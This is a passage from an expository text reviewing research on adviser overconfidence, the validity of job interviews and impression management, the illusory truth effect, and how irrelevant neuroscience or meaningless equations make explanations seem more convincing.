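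The client was really an algorithm, which Van Zant had based on the choices of earlier participants. It favoured confident advisers in the first round, but after that confidence never helped. When a prediction was wrong, each extra percentage point of confidence in it lowered by 5% the odds that the client would pay in the next round.

The advisers did not become more modest, and in the tenth round they were still more overconfident than the private group. Only the private group became slightly less confident after a wrong prediction, but this difference between the groups could be due to chance.

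Participants' average confidence was 81%, but only 53% of their predictions were right. By our calculation from Van Zant's figures, acting as an adviser added only about three percentage points of confidence, so most of the overconfidence was also present in private. The private group had no reward for stating their confidence honestly, so some of their stated confidence may have been careless rather than sincere.

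A second experiment, with 362 people, gives better evidence that advisers inflate their confidence on purpose. Each person first advised a client and then judged the same stocks privately, with a reward for honest confidence. Half of them filled in the sentence "There is a ___% chance that I can accurately tell you" where the stock would end up. The others stated the chance that the stock would end above or below the price, which drew less attention to their own skill. Only the advisers whose wording was about their own accuracy claimed more confidence to clients than they later reported privately. If they had fooled themselves, their private confidence should have been inflated too, but it was not detectably so.

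Punishment may still work under other conditions. The advisers had only ten rounds to learn, they first saw confidence rewarded, and the algorithm's decisions were partly random. Advisers who had seen a fairly strong link between overconfidence and lost business still inflated their confidence, but only 16 people had seen a very strong link. Real advisers may learn even more slowly, since they often wait months or years to find out whether a prediction was right.

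### Why do public errors cost forecasters so little?

Sah and colleagues point out that political candidates and management consultants often make predictions that are vague, conditional, or too far in the future to check. Weather forecasters and sports tipsters are easier to assess because they make frequent predictions that soon prove right or wrong. Even when an adviser has a track record, someone has to look it up, and people were less inclined to do so when the adviser sounded sure.

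Short records are also weak evidence. Suppose a pundit claims 90% confidence in every forecast but is right only 75% of the time. He still has a 24% chance of getting at least nine of his next ten forecasts right, which would make him look well calibrated. A viewer who remembers two or three of his predictions has almost no chance of noticing his overconfidence.

Even a long record may not correct a favourable first impression. On the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Yuan Chang Leong and Jamil Zaki describe experiments in which people predicted a fictional stock's price with help from advisers of differing accuracy. Participants continued to overrate the advisers even after many encounters with each. Based on their models, Leong and Zaki attribute this to participants expecting the advisers to be good and then giving too much weight to evidence that confirmed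 it. Confirmation bias alone would not have led participants to overrate the advisers systematically.

The bias disappeared when the researchers gave participants accurate expectations about each adviser at the start. They also tried an easier method: one group gave the advisers star ratings, and a new group saw the averages before beginning. But the first group's ratings were too generous and the new group overrated the advisers even more, so the ratings were a poor substitute for a record of how often each adviser had been right.

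## Do job interviews pick good workers or good interviewees?

An employer interviewing two strangers, like a client choosing between two advisers, has to choose before their work shows which of them is better. Candidates know this and prepare for the interview, so a good interview may reflect preparation more than ability to do the job.

Researchers test interviews by correlating interview scores with later job performance, usually measured by supervisors' ratings. The raw correlation understates how well interviews predict performance, partly because supervisors' ratings are noisy. Two supervisors' ratings of the same worker typically correlate at only 0.5 to 0.6. Researchers correct for this by dividing the raw correlation by the square root of the correlation between supervisors. If supervisors' ratings correlate at 0.60, the correction raises the estimate by 29%.

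The other reason is range restriction. A firm can observe the performance only of the people it hires. Suppose interview scores correlate at 0.40 with performance across all applicants, and the firm hires the half with the higher scores. The low scorers, whose poor work would have shown that the interview was informative, never start the job. Scores among the people hired have only 60% of the original spread, and their correlation with performance is about 0.25. If hiring depended only on the interview, a standard formula recovers the full value:

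r<sub>corrected</sub> = U · r / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among the people hired, and U is the spread of scores among all applicants divided by the spread among those hired. In the example, U is 1/0.60, or 1.67, and the formula turns 0.25 back into 0.40.

### How large should the correction be?

For two decades the standard figures came from *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998), a summary of 85 years of research. It put validity at 0.51 for structured interviews, which ask every candidate the same planned questions, and at 0.38 for unstructured interviews, in which interviewers ask whatever they like. Both figures came from *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994), a meta-analysis covering 86,311 people. Only 14 of its 245 studies supplied a value for U, and the meta-analysis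 used their average, 1.47, to correct all 245.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argue that this overcorrects. In most validation studies, researchers interview people who already work for the firm. The firm hired them by some other method, which narrowed the spread of their interview scores only if the two methods favour the same people. The highest correlation Sackett and colleagues could find between different selection methods was about 0.5. Even at that correlation, hiring only 30% of applicants would leave interview scores with 90% of their original spread, so U should be about 1.1. They therefore left studies of current employees uncorrected. They also added a newer meta-analysis of interviews by Huffcutt and colleagues.

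The percentages in the table use Dunlap's formula for the chance that the higher-scoring of two people is the better worker.

| Estimate | Structured interviews | Unstructured interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Raw correlation in the 1994 data | 0.28 (59%) | 0.21 (57%) |
| Corrected for supervisors' disagreement | 0.37 (62%) | 0.27 (59%) |
| Also corrected for range restriction (Schmidt and Hunter) | 0.51 (67%) | 0.38 (62%) |
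| Sackett and colleagues' revision, with newer data | 0.42 (64%) | 0.19 (56%) |

The estimate for structured interviews fell only a little, and they now rank first among selection methods because the estimate for tests of cognitive ability fell further, from 0.51 to 0.31. The estimate for unstructured interviews fell from 0.38 to 0.27 when the range correction was removed, and the rest of its drop comes from Huffcutt's data, where the raw correlation was only 0.13. Someone who rejects the argument about range restriction should therefore still lower the old figure somewhat.

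*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) disputes the case for leaving studies of current employees uncorrected. The size of the correction depends on how closely the original hiring method resembled the one under study. Sackett and colleagues think a close resemblance is uncommon, but it may be most common with interviews, since so many firms already use them to hire. If a firm had hired half its applicants with an earlier interview that correlated at 0.8 with the new one, scores would keep only 77% of their spread, and leaving the results uncorrected would be a real mistake. But 0.8 is a high correlation for two separate interviews. Under the milder conditions that Sackett and colleagues consider realistic, the correction is at most about 10%. That would raise the interview's correlation with job performance from 0.42 to 0.46, and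 an employer's chance of picking the better of two applicants from 64% to 65%.

The advantage of structured interviews is also less certain than it looks from the bottom row. Range restriction and publication bias can both distort the comparison, so Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2012) question whether structured interviews are more valid. Structured interviews came out ahead in both meta-analyses, but the raw gap was 0.07 in the older one and 0.23 in the newer.

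None of these corrections accounts for a bias that interviewers and supervisors share. If both favor charming people, charm raises both the interview score and the performance rating, which inflates the interview's validity coefficient. The violin competitions posed the same problem, because the criterion was a jury's opinion.

### Impression management

Psychologists call behaviour meant to improve how an evaluator sees one "impression management". In an interview it takes three main forms:

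- Self-promotion is talk about one's own achievements and strengths.
- Ingratiation aims to make the interviewer like the candidate, for example by complimenting the firm or claiming to share its values.
- Nonverbal display includes smiling, eye contact and an attentive posture.

All three can be honest. A candidate promotes herself when she describes a project she really led, as well as when she takes credit for a colleague's.

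Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi (2009), in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, pooled studies of impression management, meaning candidates' efforts to make a good impression. It correlated at 0.47 with interview ratings but at only 0.15 with job performance. Of two candidates, the one who does more of it has about a 66% chance of getting the higher interview rating and about a 55% chance of being the better worker.

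Interviewers seem to give impression management too much weight. In the lens model, the ideal correlation between a cue and interviewers' ratings is the cue's validity divided by R<sub>e</sub>, the accuracy of the best possible prediction. Structured interviews achieve about 0.42, so R<sub>e</sub> can reach at least that level, and the ideal correlation for impression management is at most 0.15/0.42, or 0.36. The actual correlation is 0.47. But the 0.42 includes a correction for supervisors' disagreement, and if the 0.15 doesn't, the ideal could be as high as 0.46, only 0.01 below the actual figure. The correlations also don't show that the tactics caused the good ratings, since strong candidates have more achievements to talk about.

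The effect seems smaller when interviewers have better information about candidates. In a 2014 review of structured interviews, Levashina and colleagues found that interview ratings correlated at 0.26 with self-promotion and 0.13 with tactics aimed at the interviewer. *Interviewers' Sensitivity to Impression Management Tactics in Structured Interviews* found that interviewers gave these tactics relatively little weight compared with job-related competencies. Experienced interviewers were no less sensitive to the tactics than inexperienced ones. The format mattered somewhat, with self-promotion counting most in interviews that asked candidates to describe their past behaviour, perhaps because such questions invite people to tell stories in which they did well.

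Outright deception may help candidates less than interviewers fear. The University of Lethbridge's *Deception in job interviews* found that people who scored low on the trait of honesty-humility reported more self-promotion, both deceptive and honest, with no overall effect on how well they did in the interview. The researchers suggest that the effects of the two kinds cancelled out. The study relied on candidates' own reports of their tactics, and people willing to deceive an interviewer may not be frank with a researcher either.

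### When self-presentation is part of the job

A salesperson also has to make a good impression on strangers, so a candidate who charms the interviewer may be demonstrating the skill the firm wants to hire. In that case, the interviewer would be right to reward it. An average correlation of 0.15 across many kinds of work could come from a strong link in sales and none in accounting.

Interviewers may already make some allowance for this. Some evidence suggests that self-promotion influences them less when a job involves little contact with customers, and that its effect fades in longer interviews. It is less clear whether they allow for it enough. A review by Melchers, Ingold and colleagues found only limited evidence on whether interviewers can detect self-presentation and whether it makes interviews less valid.

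A good test would compare interview behaviour with a record such as sales figures rather than with supervisors' ratings, because charm may sway supervisors as well as interviewers.

### Interviews with random answers

Employers also need to know how much an interview adds to the information they already have, which a validity coefficient doesn't measure. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, tested this by asking 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University to predict other students' grades for a semester. Each participant interviewed one student for 20 minutes before predicting that student's grades, and most also predicted the grades of a second student they had not interviewed. In both cases they knew the student's courses and previous grade average, and the researchers had told them that this average was the best statistical predictor.

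| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with actual grades |
|---|---|
| Previous average alone, used mechanically | 0.65 |
| Participants' judgment without an interview | 0.61 |
| Participants' judgment after an interview | 0.31 |

In terms of picking the better of two students, the interview reduced accuracy from about 71% to 60%. Dana and colleagues attribute this to dilution, the tendency to rely less on good information when irrelevant information surrounds it. A correlation of 0.31 would look respectable for a job interview, and the harm is visible only when you compare it with the same people's judgments made without an interview.

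In some of the interviews, participants could ask only questions with two possible answers. After a break halfway through, the interviewee secretly began to answer by a rule, regardless of what the question meant. He said yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. So he would answer yes to "Do you like hard courses?" whether or not he liked them.

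None of the participants who got random answers exposed the trick. On a four-point scale, their average agreement that the interview had given them valuable information was 3.31, compared with 3.00 for participants who asked the same type of question and got true answers, and 3.12 for those who could ask anything. Neither these differences nor the differences in accuracy were significant. Dana and colleagues use the term "sensemaking" for an interviewer's ability to fit almost any answer into a coherent story about the candidate. They give the real example of a woman who arrived 25 minutes late and whose composure impressed the hiring panel. She was composed because she had the wrong time and thought she was five minutes early.

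Half of each random interview was still truthful, so participants had some real information to interpret. A second experiment therefore included recordings in which every answer was random. Students found these as informative as truthful ones. When the researchers then revealed that half the recordings were random, 19 of the 32 students who had seen a random one still guessed that theirs was genuine.

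The evidence that interviews make predictions worse is less consistent. In the second experiment, predictions correlated with grades at 0.28 after watching an interview and 0.26 without one, so the interview made little difference. Previous grades were also a weaker guide for these students (0.37), so there was less useful information for an interview to dilute. The first experiment involved only five interviewees and seven sets of semester grades, and its statistical test allowed for chance differences among the interviewers but not among the students they judged. Interviews might have harmed predictions less with other interviewees.

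Kausel (2016) and his collaborators extended the test to experienced managers. According to Scientific American, the managers tried to pick the better of two real airline employees from their scores on tests of intelligence and conscientiousness. Some managers also saw scores from unstructured interviews, which made their choices worse. This makes it harder to attribute the grade experiment's result to the students' inexperience. The managers only read the scores, so interviews can mislead even people who never met the candidate.

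People don't expect these results. Dana and colleagues described their first experiment to 169 other students and asked which kind of interview, if any, they would want to help them predict grades accurately. Of these students, 57% preferred an interview with random answers to no interview.

### The students Houston first rejected

In 1979 the Texas legislature required the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more students late in the season. The school had rejected these applicants, largely because of unstructured interviews, so admitting them created an unplanned test of the interviewers' judgment. Dana and colleagues describe the results, which DeVaul and colleagues reported in 1987. By the end of medical school and one more year of training, the initially rejected students did not differ meaningfully from the others in drop-out rates, academic or clinical performance,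 or honours.

The Houston case largely avoids range restriction, because the school ended up training people its interviewers had rejected. But it is better evidence against a strong interview effect than against a weak one, so it can't show that the interviews were worthless. If the students accepted at first had scored 1.5 standard deviations higher in the interviews, and the interviews had a validity of 0.19, those students should later have outperformed the other 50 by about 0.3 standard deviations. A comparison with only 50 students on one side could easily miss a gap that small.

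Other medical schools have reported modest benefits. *The roles of personal interview and cognitive abilities at admission* linked higher interview grades to a better chance of being a top-rated trainee in internal medicine six years later. But the result was barely significant (p = 0.049). The link was weaker and no longer significant among students evaluated by at least three people, whose ratings should have been the most reliable.

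*Comparison of communication skills between medical students* found no difference in academic results between students admitted to Sweden's Karolinska Institutet after interviews and those admitted on academic merit. The interviewed students did seem to include fewer poor communicators, which is plausible because an interviewer can observe communication directly. Three of the researchers had helped run the school's interviews, so an independent replication would be useful.

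## Why do easily processed statements seem truer?

A smooth lecture is easy to follow, and that ease may itself persuade people. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency and have studied its effects mostly with single written statements. Such statements are convenient because each is either true or false, and no speaker's manner can sway the reader.

*Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024) describes how fluency, the ease with which people process a claim, could affect belief. People respond to this ease as well as to the claim's content. Ease can be a good reason for belief, since a coherent argument is easier to follow than a muddled one, but it can also come from something irrelevant, such as clear print or having seen the sentence before. People notice the ease more readily than its cause, so they count it in the claim's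 favour even when it is irrelevant. People also like things better when they are easy to perceive (Wänke and Hansen, *Relative Processing Fluency*, 2015), so fluency could raise ratings of quality as well as truth.

### Repeated statements

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, had college students rate their confidence in the truth of 60 claims at each of three sessions, held two weeks apart. All the claims sounded plausible, but few students would have known which ones were correct. One false example, quoted in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, was that only technically advanced societies have divorce. Some statements appeared in every session, and students became more inclined to believe these, whether they were true or false. Ratings of the other statements did not change.

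Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants first read a set of statements, often rating how interesting each one is. They then judge the truth of a longer list that mixes those statements with new ones.

*The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) pooled the early research and measured the effect in two ways. Truth ratings of the same statement rose by 0.39 standard deviations between the first and second encounter. The gap between repeated and new statements in the same test was larger, at 0.53. One possible reason is that new statements seem less convincing among familiar ones. If so, the smaller figure is a better guide to what happens when someone hears a claim again.

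*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies and 31,184 participants. Small studies reported larger effects, as in the research on teaching ratings. An earlier review had also found that 96% of studies reported significant results, which suggests that some null results were never published. But after correcting for the larger effects in small studies, the meta-analysis still found an illusory truth effect of 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44).

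The effect also appears in registered reports, where a journal reviews the research plan before the researchers collect data. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The trajectory of truth*, tested people immediately, a day, a week and a month after they first saw the statements. Repeated statements seemed truer at all four intervals, though the advantage shrank with time.

In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) ran another registered report with 296 American adults. An earlier study had found that repetition had about four times as much effect on trivia as on conspiracy theories. But its conspiracy theories were less plausible to begin with, and repetition does little for statements that seem obviously false. So Bowes and Fazio matched each conspiracy theory with an equally plausible piece of false trivia.

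| Average rating (1 = definitely false, 6 = definitely true) | New | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 2.83 | 2.91 |
| False trivia | 2.80 | 2.95 |

The two increases did not differ significantly (p = 0.061), but a statistical comparison favoured "no difference" by only 1.7 to 1, so repetition may still have a somewhat smaller effect on conspiracy theories. The average rating in both cases stayed on the "false" side of the scale. One repetition made people slightly less sure that the statements were false, without convincing them that they were true.

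Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that belief rose with the number of repetitions. Trivia has no obvious motive behind it, but when people hear the same advertising message repeatedly, they may start to see it as an attempt to persuade them and believe it less.

### Does knowing the answer help?

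In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made statements seem truer even when participants knew about the subject. Researchers had long assumed that repetition could sway people only when they did not know the answer.

They then compared two models of how people combine knowledge with fluency. In one, people search their memory first and rely on fluency only if they find nothing. In the other, a statement that feels easy enough gets the answer "true" before any search. Let K be the chance that a person retrieves the right answer, F the chance that fluency leads to the answer "true", and G the chance of guessing "true". The probability that someone calls a false statement true is then:

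- Knowledge first: (1 − K) · [F + (1 − F) · G]
- Fluency first: F + (1 − F) · (1 − K) · G

The models make the same prediction when nobody knows the answer, but very different ones when most people do. In this invented example, G is 0.5 and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.2.

| Chance of calling a false statement true | Knowledge first, new / repeated | Fluency first, new / repeated |
|---|---|---|
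| Nobody knows the answer (K = 0) | 55% / 60% | 55% / 60% |
| Most people know it (K = 0.9) | 5.5% / 6% | 14.5% / 24% |

The fluency-first model fitted the 2015 data better. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) argues that this comparison was unfair because the other model was built on the assumption that people recognise a falsehood as easily as a truth. Recognising a falsehood should be harder, because people have to recall the correct fact and notice that the statement conflicts with it. Once the researchers allowed for this, the two models fitted seven existing datasets about equally well.

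To distinguish between the knowledge-first and fluency-first models, the researchers gave 198 people a mix of true statements, plausible falsehoods and highly implausible falsehoods. Repetition raised belief by 0.37 standard deviations for the true statements, 0.25 for the plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for the implausible ones. Only the knowledge-first model fitted this pattern well.

A further experiment, with 126 students in Germany, gave less clear results. Before each statement, the students saw either a helpful hint or an irrelevant fact. For example, before judging whether a helicopter is an airplane without an engine, they might read that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. The hints made students much more accurate, which should have reduced the influence of fluency on their judgments, but they did not shrink the repetition effect. The knowledge-first model again fitted the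 data better than its rival, but neither fitted well. Knowledge seems to give partial protection, and it is most useful against plainly absurd claims.

### Legible print and rhyming sayings

Repeating a statement makes it easier to read, but it may also strengthen the links in memory between the things the statement mentions, so that the claim seems to fit what a person already knows. To test whether ease alone can make a statement seem truer, researchers need to make it easier to process without repeating it.

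In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) used colour to make statements easier or harder to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white background. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. Students judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones significantly more often.

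This supports the fluency explanation, but the effect was small. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) put it at 0.13 standard deviations, roughly a third of the corrected effect of repetition. An experiment that shows each person both kinds of print would need about 465 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it, assuming that a person's ratings of the two kinds correlate at 0.5. Researchers have also studied legibility much less than repetition (*Processing of veracity cues*, 2025), so it is harder to be sure that the effect is real.

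The colour effect is also far smaller than the advantage Carpenter's lecturer gained by speaking smoothly. Rating a lecturer is different from judging a statement, but a gap this large suggests that ease of processing only partly explains her ratings. Students probably also took hesitation as a sign that she did not know her subject.

Rhyme also makes a sentence easier to process. People already trust familiar sayings more than new statements of the same idea. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) describe how students rated a well-known saying about how people choose companions as more accurate than a plain paraphrase, even though other sayings and research on attraction contradict it. But this trust may be reasonable. *If It Talks Like the Truth*, in The American Scholar, points out that people may think a saying has lasted because it holds some truth.

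McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000), in *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)*, took 30 rhyming sayings that their participants did not know and replaced the last word of each with a synonym that did not rhyme. For example, "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" became "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". Participants judged the rhyming versions to be more accurate descriptions of human behaviour. The advantage shrank when the researchers cautioned them to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning, as we would expect if people had been mistaking the pleasure of the rhyme for insight.

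The synonyms make the result less certain. "Unmasks" is a slightly odd word for what alcohol does, and "riches" doesn't mean quite the same thing as "treasure", the word it replaced in another saying. Some of the originals may have seemed more accurate because they used a better word. A better test would also reword sayings that never rhymed, to measure how much the substitution alone lowers perceived accuracy.

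### When ease is a good sign of truth

Believing a familiar statement can be sensible. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a person has already come across 40% of the true statements about a subject but only 20% of the false ones. She then meets a statement that she would otherwise give a 50% chance of being true. If it feels familiar, the chance rises to

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 67%

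According to Christian Unkelbach and others, people learn from experience that fluent statements tend to be true. Illusory truth experiments remove this connection by repeating true and false statements equally often. In Funder's terms, participants who still trust familiar statements make an error, but trusting them may not be a mistake in ordinary life.

If people have learned to link fluency with truth, they should also be able to learn the opposite. In experiments where the easily processed training statements are false, participants do begin to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. But Silva and colleagues found that this reversal was harder to teach with repetition than with colour contrast, and when people learned it from colours, it did not carry over to repeated statements. This suggests either that the habit of trusting familiar claims is especially well practised or that repetition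 also makes claims seem truer in some way besides fluency.

People may also fail to notice when familiarity stops being a useful cue. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, showed 527 people 60 claims about invented products, each for at least five seconds. For one group, 60% of the claims were labelled "Advertising" and 20% "Study". For the other group, the proportions were reversed. Repetition raised belief equally in both groups. Repeated claims labelled as advertising were not rated significantly lower than the other repeated claims (p = 0.052).

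Earlier research had shown that people notice these proportions and use them to guess where a claim came from, so the participants had probably noticed how much advertising they saw. They did not use that knowledge to judge whether claims were true. But an advertisement can be accurate, and 60 claims are few compared with a lifetime of mostly honest conversation. In a stronger test, people would learn, claim by claim, that most of what they had read was false.

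### Making text harder to read

If easy text makes people more likely to accept what they read, difficult text might make them think more carefully. In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues reported evidence for this. Students did better on problems that have an obvious but wrong answer when the font was hard to read. The finding was attractive because it offered teachers and examiners a nearly free way to improve reasoning.

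*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer and colleagues, 2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found that hard-to-read fonts had no effect on how many problems people solved. A 2018 meta-analysis by Xie and colleagues found that hard-to-read text did not reliably improve learning either.

These failures are not evidence against the illusory truth effect, because a feeling of ease can affect a judgment even if difficulty does not make anyone think harder. They are also consistent with the benefit of active classes at Harvard, where students put the extra effort into solving physics problems, while a hard-to-read font only gives readers practice in deciphering letters.

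### What reduces the effect?

People who reason well do not escape the illusory truth effect, and paying participants for accurate answers does not remove it. What they do when they first meet a statement matters more, as Ye and colleagues found:

| First encounter with the statement | Effect of repetition, in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Participants only read or heard it | 0.47 (0.34 to 0.60) |
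| Participants did an unrelated task, such as rating its interest | 0.42 (0.34 to 0.50) |
| Participants judged whether it was true | 0.10 (−0.03 to 0.23) |
| Researchers indicated that it was false | −0.18 (−0.33 to −0.03) |

The last row covers several methods, and some worked much better than others. Correcting people after they had read the statements made repeated falsehoods seem considerably less true than new ones (−1.12), while attaching a label had no detectable effect (0.04). Each figure comes from fewer than ten results. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference.

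Judging truth at the first encounter is the more practical method, because nobody has to know the right answer in advance. In Bell and colleagues' other experiment, participants judged each product claim as they read it, and repetition then had no effect. It is unclear why this works. One explanation is that people use what they know when asked whether a claim is true. This fits experiments described in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, in which judging truth did not protect people from obscure falsehoods, such as the claim that Garfield was the twenty-first US president. But Bell's products were invented, so participants knew nothing about them, and judging the claims still removed the effect. Those participants may have remembered their first answer and repeated it, since the test came only a minute or so later.

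That would also fit with Ye and colleagues' report that the protection fades after about two days. Hasher's students had judged the truth of every statement from the start, yet the repeated ones still seemed truer two weeks later.

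## Do jargon and deep-sounding nonsense make explanations more convincing?

Technical language should make an explanation less convincing if people tend to believe what they find easy to read. But it can also suggest that the writer knows something the reader doesn't, which may make the explanation more convincing even when the technical part adds nothing. To test this, researchers have added irrelevant brain science, a meaningless equation or needlessly long words to ordinary texts.

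### Irrelevant neuroscience

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people short descriptions of psychological phenomena, each followed by an explanation. One phenomenon was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble setting aside their own point of view. The bad one was circular, saying only that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some participants read versions that also attributed the effect to circuits in the frontal lobes. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* points out that additions like this mostly restated the phenomenon in the language of neuroscience. They therefore couldn't repair a circular explanation.

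A group of 81 novices rated how satisfying the explanations were, from −3 to +3:

| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Circular | −0.73 | 0.16 |

Novices could tell good explanations from circular ones. Adding neuroscience had almost no effect on ratings of the good explanations, but it moved the circular ones from unsatisfying to slightly satisfying. An early critique in Discover magazine, *Critiquing a Classic*, objected that nobody can say whether a rise on such a scale is large or small. One way to judge is to compare it with the effect of giving a real reason, since good explanations without neuroscience scored 1.59 points higher than circular ones. Adding neuroscience to the circular explanations raised their score by 0.89 points, more than half as much.

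Weisberg and her colleagues also tested students taking a neuroscience course, who gave higher ratings to explanations that included neuroscience, both at the start and at the end of the semester. But neuroscience experts rated circular explanations no higher with neuroscience than without it, and they rated good explanations lower with it.

Adding neuroscience also makes an explanation longer, and people prefer longer explanations. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) separated the two effects in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* and found that length and neuroscience each raised ratings independently. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes two further experiments in which they asked people to choose between a good explanation and a bad one. People usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. Any reference to the brain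 had the same effect, even without technical vocabulary.

Readers may have a good reason to like the additions. The Psychologist argued that the supposedly superfluous brain research in a later experiment, which used popular articles on education, came from real studies and gave the claims some independent support. That is a fair objection to that experiment, but it is less convincing against the 2008 one, where the experts thought the additions made good explanations worse.

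### Pictures of the brain

In 2008 David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that readers found the reasoning in a short science article more convincing when it came with a brain image than with a bar chart or no picture. The finding worried lawyers as well as scientists, because brain scans had begun to appear in court.

Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, found little evidence that brain images have undue influence. McCabe and Castel's images showed information that the bar charts left out, so readers could sensibly have found them more persuasive. The larger problem was that other researchers couldn't reproduce the result. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, wanted to build on the effect. When their first attempts failed, they ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. They combined these with the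 original data and concluded that a brain image has little or no influence on whether people agree with an article.

Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) compared explanations with no neuroscience, explanations with irrelevant neuroscience text, and explanations with both that text and a brain image. The text raised ratings, but adding the image didn't raise them further. People seem to respond to the idea that the brain is involved, not to the look of a scan.

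Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of explanations more than irrelevant social science or irrelevant material from prestigious natural sciences did. In a passage quoted in Man Without Qualities' *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (2015), they concluded that the bias is specific to neuroscience and that prestige doesn't easily account for it. They suggested that ordinary people regard the brain as the best explanation of the mind.

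Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) gave a more general account. They tested explanations from several sciences and found that people preferred those with irrelevant information about smaller parts or more fundamental processes, such as chemistry in an explanation of a biological fact. On this account, neuroscience would appeal to readers of psychology because the brain is one level below the mind. The two findings are compatible if people look for detail from the next level down, because physics would then be too far below psychology to seem like an explanation. The preference is reasonable, since many good scientific explanations describe the parts of a thing, and it misleads readers only when the parts explain nothing.

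In a recent meta-analysis of 60 experiments from 28 publications, Bennett and McLaughlin found that adding neuroscience made explanations mildly more convincing. The effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, although results varied a lot between experiments. It was stronger with text than with brain images, and stronger when the same people saw material with and without neuroscience. Magazine readers normally see only one version, so the experiments that let people compare probably overstate the effect on them.

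The effect also depended on what people were asked. Adding neuroscience made people feel more satisfied and think they had understood better, but it had less effect on how convincing they found a claim or what verdict they gave as mock jurors. Feeling that one has understood is also a poor guide to learning. *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 50 studies, found that interesting but irrelevant details in teaching materials slightly reduce what students learn, by 0.16 standard deviations.

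### A meaningless equation

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics to social science in mid-career and thought his new colleagues sometimes used mathematics just to make papers look impressive. To test whether this works, he recruited 200 American adults online who reported having a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research (*The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson, 2012). Each read the abstracts of two well-cited papers and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One was about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job seekers.

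Eriksson added a sentence to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. It announced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave this equation, adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times:

T<sub>PP</sub> = T<sub>0</sub> − fT<sub>0</sub>d<sub>f</sub>² − fT<sub>P</sub>d<sub>f</sub>

Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything that the symbols could stand for. The abstract with the equation still scored 4.7 points higher on average. The advantage depended on the reader's field (we calculated the confidence intervals from the published means and spreads):

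| Field of degree | Readers | Average advantage of the equation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |

Experience of reading research did not help. Readers who had seen over 100 reports favoured the equation at least as much as those who had seen 10 to 100. The readers who resisted the equation, like the neuroscience experts, were those best able to check what had been added. Eriksson notes that he didn't test whether this ability explained their resistance, and that people with science degrees may differ from the others in more than mathematical training.

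The experiment also can't show that the equation itself impressed readers. The added sentence claimed that the researchers had developed a model, so readers who believed it would think the paper contained extra work. A third version that mentioned the model in words, without the symbols, would have separated the effect of the equation from the effect of that claim. Eriksson also couldn't check participants' degrees. He had advertised for people with postgraduate qualifications, so some of the online workers may have falsely claimed one to take part.

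### Obscure writing and long words

Besides adding neuroscience or equations to a text, a writer can make the same content harder to read. Two well-known papers reached opposite conclusions about the effect.

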